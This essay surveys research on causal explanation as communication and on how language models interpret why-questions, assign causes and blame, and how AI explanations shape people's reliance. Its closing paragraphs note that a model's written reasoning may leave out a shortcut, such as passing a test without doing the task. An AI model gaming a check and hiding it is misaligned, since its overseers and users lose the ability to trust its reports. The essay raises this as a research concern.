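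In the example, replacing the roof is worth 0 whatever the cause. Keeping it is worth 1 if the drought alone was to blame and −1 otherwise. A neighbor who tends to choose the better option but sometimes errs (β = 1) replaces the roof 73% of the time after hearing about the thatch and 58% of the time after hearing about the drought. A perfectly rational neighbor would replace it after either answer, or with no answer, so what the neighbor hears affects the choice only if the neighbor is fallible.

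Speakers also count a statement's drawbacks against it, such as the effort of saying and understanding it. This explains why they often leave out true causes. "Because of the thatch and the drought" would tell the neighbor more but be no more help with the roof. But if two roommates have both been drinking someone's milk and the owner wants to confront whoever did it, naming both is probably worth the extra words.

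Harding and colleagues propose the *manipulation game* as a stand-in when speakers don't know what the listener wants to do. In the game, the situation arises again, with each cause present or absent according to its usual odds. The listener picks one cause to change and wins if this changes whether the outcome occurs. Suppose 20% of roofs are thatched and there is a drought 80% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof matters only when there is a drought, so a listener who changes the roof wins 80% of the time, and one who changes the drought wins 20% of the time. If either is enough, changing the roof matters only when there is no drought, so a listener who changes the roof wins 20% of the time, and one who changes the drought wins 80% of the time. These are the same numbers as for the colliding balls.

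The usual pattern follows from this. After hearing that the thatch was a cause, the literal listener considers it possible that the fire needed only the thatch, that it needed both causes, or that either was enough. Averaged over these three structures, changing the roof succeeds two thirds of the time and changing the drought one third, so the listener will act on the roof. Similarly, a listener who hears about the drought will act on the drought. A speaker who knows that the fire needed both should therefore cite the thatch, the abnormal cause, and one who knows that either was enough should cite the drought.

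Finally, the *pragmatic listener* asks why the speaker chose this statement over the others. Suppose Bob is late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he also forgot last week. Charlie is cross, and Bob asks a friend why. The friend says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but he can infer that the birthday wasn't, because the friend would have mentioned it. He can safely apologize just for being late. The same reasoning lets a listener infer the causal structure from the odds, or the odds from the structure, as participants did in the earlier experiments.

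This last step has a gap. The derivation requires a listener who thinks one of the two events might not have been a cause, but participants in those experiments had no such doubt. If a listener already knows that both balls had to get through, "because A" and "because B" are both true. The literal listener learns nothing from either, so the speaker has no reason to prefer one, and the pragmatic listener can infer nothing from the speaker's choice. A slight doubt would restore the inference if people always chose the best option, but they don't. The model for the switch game avoids the problem by assuming that the teammate will act on the switch she hears about.

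Harding and colleagues build on a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who also judge explanations relative to what someone knows. For Halpern and Pearl, the person must know that the event happened but not that the cited factor was present. The factor must be an actual cause in every situation the person considers possible where it is present, and the explanation must contain nothing superfluous. Harding and colleagues keep only the requirement that the person knows the event happened. For example, "because the roof was thatched" was a good answer even though the neighbor could see that the burning house had a thatched roof. They replace the other rules with a single measure, which is how much better the listener does with the explanation than without it.

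### Objections

The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that philosophers should study how scientists communicate explanations only to get a clearer view of the explanatory facts, much as an astronomer might study how the atmosphere distorts light only to see the stars more clearly. Harding and colleagues reply that several features philosophers value in explanations come from communication. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it is red" is a better explanation than "because it is scarlet", although both are true. They derive this from what a listener would conclude. Someone buying new targets who heard "scarlet" would wrongly infer that crimson ones wouldn't work.

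Strevens could correctly answer that the theory assumes causal facts that hold before anyone speaks. Potochnik (2016), in *Scientific Explanation*, allows for both sides by requiring that an explanation show what in the world was responsible and be able to give its audience understanding. A list of causes can't fully account for causal selection, since both balls are on the list and people still prefer one.

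A theory based on future usefulness also seems to favor the wrong explanation in some cases. If a patient takes an effective medicine but recovers for some other reason, the medicine doesn't explain the recovery, however useful it would be to know about. Kirfel and colleagues left this problem open in their earlier article. The later theory addresses it by making "because" true only of actual causes, so that usefulness decides only among causes that contributed. But the theory relies on the notion of an actual cause without explaining it. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard call that notion "notoriously bewildering" in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter version of the paper. They also admit that more work is needed on cases such as scientific inquiry, where the person asking why may never have a concrete decision to make.

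Broken rules are harder to explain, because the calculation with the balls depends on how often each event happens, and professors who take pens against the rules may do so as often as anyone else. Kirfel, Harding and colleagues suggest that people blame those whose behavior needs to change. But like the blame theories, this doesn't explain why people cite the rule-*keeper* when one person was enough to cause the outcome. One could borrow the idea that P measures how readily a possibility comes to mind, but then it is no longer clear that the cited cause is the most useful one to act on.

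Speakers may also want to tell listeners something other than where to act. Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025), in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, studied how people explain events when they can see only some of the causes and must infer some of what happened. Their 284 participants showed the familiar signs of causal selection, but they cited unobserved causes more often than a model combining existing theories of inference and selection predicted. Droop and colleagues suggest that people may prefer explanations that pass on what they have inferred. The communication-first theory, which was not the model they tested, can accommodate such a preference because telling listeners about causes they don't know of often helps them more. Still, the finding suggests that the best cause to cite is sometimes the one the listener would have missed, even if another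 would be better to act on.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that the listener may be unnecessary to the explanation. The participants who judged the colliding balls weren't advising anyone, yet they still showed the usual pattern. Adam Morris and colleagues proposed in 2018 that causal judgments help people keep track of which interventions work. On their account, a person who repeatedly judges whether something was a cause builds up an estimate of how well acting on it would bring about the outcome. If that is right, people could find the useful causes for their own purposes and then simply report them. Harding and colleagues suggest that people who judge causes alone are imagining a listener who is playing the manipulation game, but they leave explaining things to oneself for later work.

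The switch game can't settle this, because the participant and the teammate had the same goal and could do the same things to the switches. A better test would give them different abilities, for example by letting the speaker change only the blue switch and the listener only the orange one. A speaker who was thinking of the listener would then cite the orange switch.

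## Explanations that AI systems give and interpret

The theory of explanation as communication doesn't require both parties to be human. Someone might ask a chatbot why a cake collapsed and change whatever it names as the cause, and a customer-service chatbot has to work out what people mean by "Why did you cancel my order?" Gerstenberg and his colleagues have tested how language models, the systems behind chatbots, interpret why-questions and judge causes and responsibility. They have also studied how explanations affect the people who read them. The theory implies that people infer unstated facts from the cause an AI system cites, as they do with human speakers, but the researchers don't appear to have tested this.

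### Working out what a why-question means

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. The money's location doesn't explain that, since most people know banks hold money and don't rob them. Researchers call the unstated alternative in a why-question its *foil*, and the same cause can be a good answer with one foil and useless with another.

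Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people infer the foil by giving 200 participants 15 short vignettes (five scenarios in three versions each). In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. About 50 participants chose from three options what the questioner had meant. The others, in three groups, never saw the question. The first group said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. The second said which alternative was closest to what she did, and the third said what could have happened instead.

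Judgments of what could have happened instead best predicted the foil, accounting for 67% of the variation in how often participants chose each option (R² = 0.67), compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for predictions made beforehand. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that listeners use the event itself as a clue. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would help but the window wouldn't. At first, Frank seems as likely as Sally to do something. Once Sally has opened the window, she seems to be hot too or to want to help Frank, so a listener would wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

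The researchers then asked four language models the same questions, 50 times each. They checked whether each model's choice of foil fitted its own judgments of what could have happened instead, and how often its most frequent choice matched people's.

| | Variation in foil choices explained by "what could have happened instead" | Vignettes where the top choice matched people's |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | – |
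| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 10 of 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% | 12 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 5 of 15 |

The percentages measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, not how well it understands the question. Llama matched people's top choice more often than GPT-5.2 did, although Llama's answers were less consistent. Qwen did no better than random guessing, which would match people's top choice in about five vignettes.

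Even the better models did not match the spread of people's answers. Participants often disagreed about the foil, so the researchers also compared how often people and models gave each answer, using a measure that penalizes a model for rarely giving an answer that many people gave. Lower scores are better. Using one half of the participants to predict the other half gave a score of 0.86, while the models scored between 1.65 and 2.63. Picking all three options equally often would score about 1.10, better than any of the models. The models probably scored badly because they almost always gave the same letter, even where people were divided.

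Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who use chatbots may need to state the foil, for example by asking why a chatbot recommended one laptop *rather than the cheaper one*. That is sensible advice, but chatbots can probably do better than they did in the experiment. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first or ask what the questioner meant, and newer models have appeared since.

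### Judging causes and responsibility

A chatbot that understands the question still has to pick a cause, and its choice will be informative only if it picks causes roughly as people do. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of language models with people, using 144 stories from 20 psychology papers. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it, Billy climbs on although he isn't allowed to, and the horse breaks. For each story, 25 people said whether someone like Billy had caused the outcome, and the researchers sorted the answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". GPT-4 did best, but its answers matched people's category for only 43% of the stories, compared with about a third for guessing.

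They also estimated how much each feature of a story changed the answers. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to say "yes" when an event was abnormal. This effect was stronger in one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and absent in the smallest models. People were also more likely to call something a cause if it broke a rule than if it was merely unusual, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern. In ten causal stories where GPT-4 disagreed with people, its explanations always got the facts of the story right, which suggests that it weighed those facts differently.

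These models are long out of date. The analysis also examined one feature at a time, so it doesn't show whether models, like people, tend to cite the abnormal cause when both causes are needed and the normal one when either is enough. Listeners need that difference to infer the causal structure from an explanation.

Two later studies examined credit and blame. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) described a game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant's force is their strength multiplied by their effort, and the pair lifts the box if their combined force is at least its weight.

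Suppose the box weighs 8. One contestant has a strength of 4 and makes a 75% effort, and the other has a strength of 10 and makes a 30% effort. Each exerts a force of 3, so the lift fails. Someone who judges by force will blame them equally, while someone who judges by effort will blame the stronger contestant. Someone who considers what could have happened will also blame the stronger contestant, because a 50% effort from them would have been enough, whereas full effort from the weaker one would have raised the total only to 7.

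People's judgments in such cases fit a formula that combines actual effort with what each contestant could have changed. The formula's predictions correlated with those judgments at 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. Xiang and colleagues gave 55 scenarios to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4, and a formula based on force alone best fit the judgments of all three models. When two contestants exerted equal force, the models gave them similar credit or blame, regardless of how hard each had tried.

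The evidence for this bias is stronger for failures than for successes. When the lift failed, GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.71 with the force formula and only 0.46 with people's answers. When it succeeded, they correlated at 0.82 with the formula and 0.90 with people's answers, so people's answers predicted GPT-4's better than the formula did. *Actual or counterfactual?* (2025), the same team's follow-up with ten models from three companies, again found that the models differed from people mainly in judging failures. Larger models came closer to people, but the force formula still described most of them best.

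This difference could mislead someone who reads a model's judgment as if a person had written it. Davis and colleagues found that when people learn who received more blame, they often infer who didn't try hard. A manager who reads an AI system's report blaming one employee for a failed project might conclude that the employee was lazy, even though the report was based only on how much each person produced. Xiang and colleagues didn't test how people interpret the models' judgments, so this is only a prediction.

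### Whether explanations help their readers

Harding and colleagues measure an explanation by how much better the listener does with it than without it. Many explanations of AI predictions do badly by this standard. People often accept an AI system's recommendation even when it is wrong, which researchers call *overreliance*. According to *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, papers have repeatedly found that explanations don't reduce overreliance.

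Helena Vasconcelos, Gerstenberg and others proposed a remedy in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (2023). They argued that engaging with an explanation has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that changing these could lead people to make fewer mistakes. If so, an explanation that takes as much work to check as doing the task will do little good.

Language models can now explain predictions in fluent prose, but this doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The readers were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people. In one task, they estimated how large the forecast's error was, given either no explanation, a real one, or a placebo (an explanation of a different week's forecast).

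| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Placebo | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were too small to be reliable. Confidence rose slightly with both kinds of text, although the placebo's effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Explanations were more harmful when the researchers gave the forecasting program misleading data. Readers recognized the resulting forecasts as unreliable 30% of the time without an explanation, but only 15% of the time with one.

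Experiments with people also give little reason to expect explanations to improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make judgments such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw its explanation. The explanations didn't make people more accurate. People who saw neutrally worded explanations followed the predictions more often. A further analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

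Studies differ on how AI systems' explanations affect people's confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet their confidence rose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect on confidence. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), a language model's explanations raised both confidence and accuracy, but only 20 volunteers took part.

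The kind of explanation may matter. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw either the answer alone or the answer with one of four kinds of text, and judged whether it was correct. The paper's accuracy figures imply these rates of acceptance:

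| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their results for reasoning are more favorable than that suggests, since seeing the model's reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. Text with arguments both for and against was the only kind that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but with just 25 people per group, a difference of six points could easily be due to chance.

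### Testing an explanation on a simulated listener

If an explanation is meant to help someone act, one way to judge it is to simulate what the listener would do. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) tried this with directions to a hidden treasure in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*. These explanations answer "how" rather than "why", but their success is easy to measure.

Fifty people each wrote directions for finding treasure on 24 maps, producing 1,200 explanations. The writers saw the whole map and knew that their partner would see only the nearby area. A language model then translated each explanation into guidance for a simulated listener on which moves to make and which places to head for. The listener searched for the treasure, requesting a new translation whenever the guidance failed. An explanation scored well if the listener usually found the treasure, took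 a short path and seldom needed a new translation.

Zhou and colleagues picked a high-, a middle- and a low-scoring explanation for each map and tested them on people. One low-scoring example was "Proceed as best you can to the top right of the map." A high-scoring one guided the reader between landmarks, such as from a wooden box to a wall. Fifty participants rated the better-scoring explanations as more helpful. Another 50 searched without directions and 150 searched with them. Directions shortened the path by about eight steps on average, and going from low to middle quality, or from middle to high, shortened it by nearly four more.

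The scores predicted people's ratings much better than explanation length did. But people liked some long explanations with exact step counts that the simulated listener followed badly, because one misplaced step made all the later ones wrong. The listener also did well with some terse directions that people found unhelpful. A chatbot could perhaps use this method to choose among several drafts of an explanation, but in this study people wrote all the explanations and the language model only interpreted them. The method would also need a good model of the particular reader, and Zhou and colleagues gave every simulated listener the same abilities and knowledge.

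### Choosing which alternative to show

AI systems could also use simulation to produce explanations. In *When AI meets counterfactuals* (2025), Kirfel and colleagues discuss the ethics of *counterfactual world simulation models*, AI systems that would simulate how an event would have gone if something had been different. They see risks in choosing which alternatives to simulate and in how a system presents the results.

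The first risk is another form of causal selection. Suppose a speeding driver hits a cyclist who has no lights. In one simulation the car is slower, in another the bicycle has lights, and in both the driver stops in time. Both simulations may be accurate, but a jury that watched only the first would probably hold the driver responsible, while a jury that watched only the second might blame the cyclist. Even an accurate simulator would therefore need a principle for choosing what to show, and people's usual habits of selecting causes may be a poor guide when they reflect a wish to blame.

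### When the cited cause isn't the real one

The theory also implies a risk that these experiments didn't test. Suppose a bank's AI system tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she recently changed jobs. If she interprets this as she would a person's explanation, she may conclude that her debts weren't the problem and that she should wait a few months and apply again. Her reasoning works only if the system picks causes much as a person would and the job change really affected the decision. If the system refused the loan because of her debts, the false explanation misleads her about her finances and about what to do next.

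An explanation can also mislead by leaving out a cause. In the example from Harding and colleagues, Bob infers that Charlie isn't cross about the forgotten birthday, because his friend would have mentioned it if he were. Someone reading a language model's written reasoning might similarly assume that it would include any shortcut the model took, such as passing a test without doing the task.

That assumption is risky, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what produced its answer. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that such reasoning doesn't faithfully represent the model's computations, and they note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of the full text. If a model takes a shortcut without mentioning it, readers may wrongly infer from the omission that it did the work honestly.
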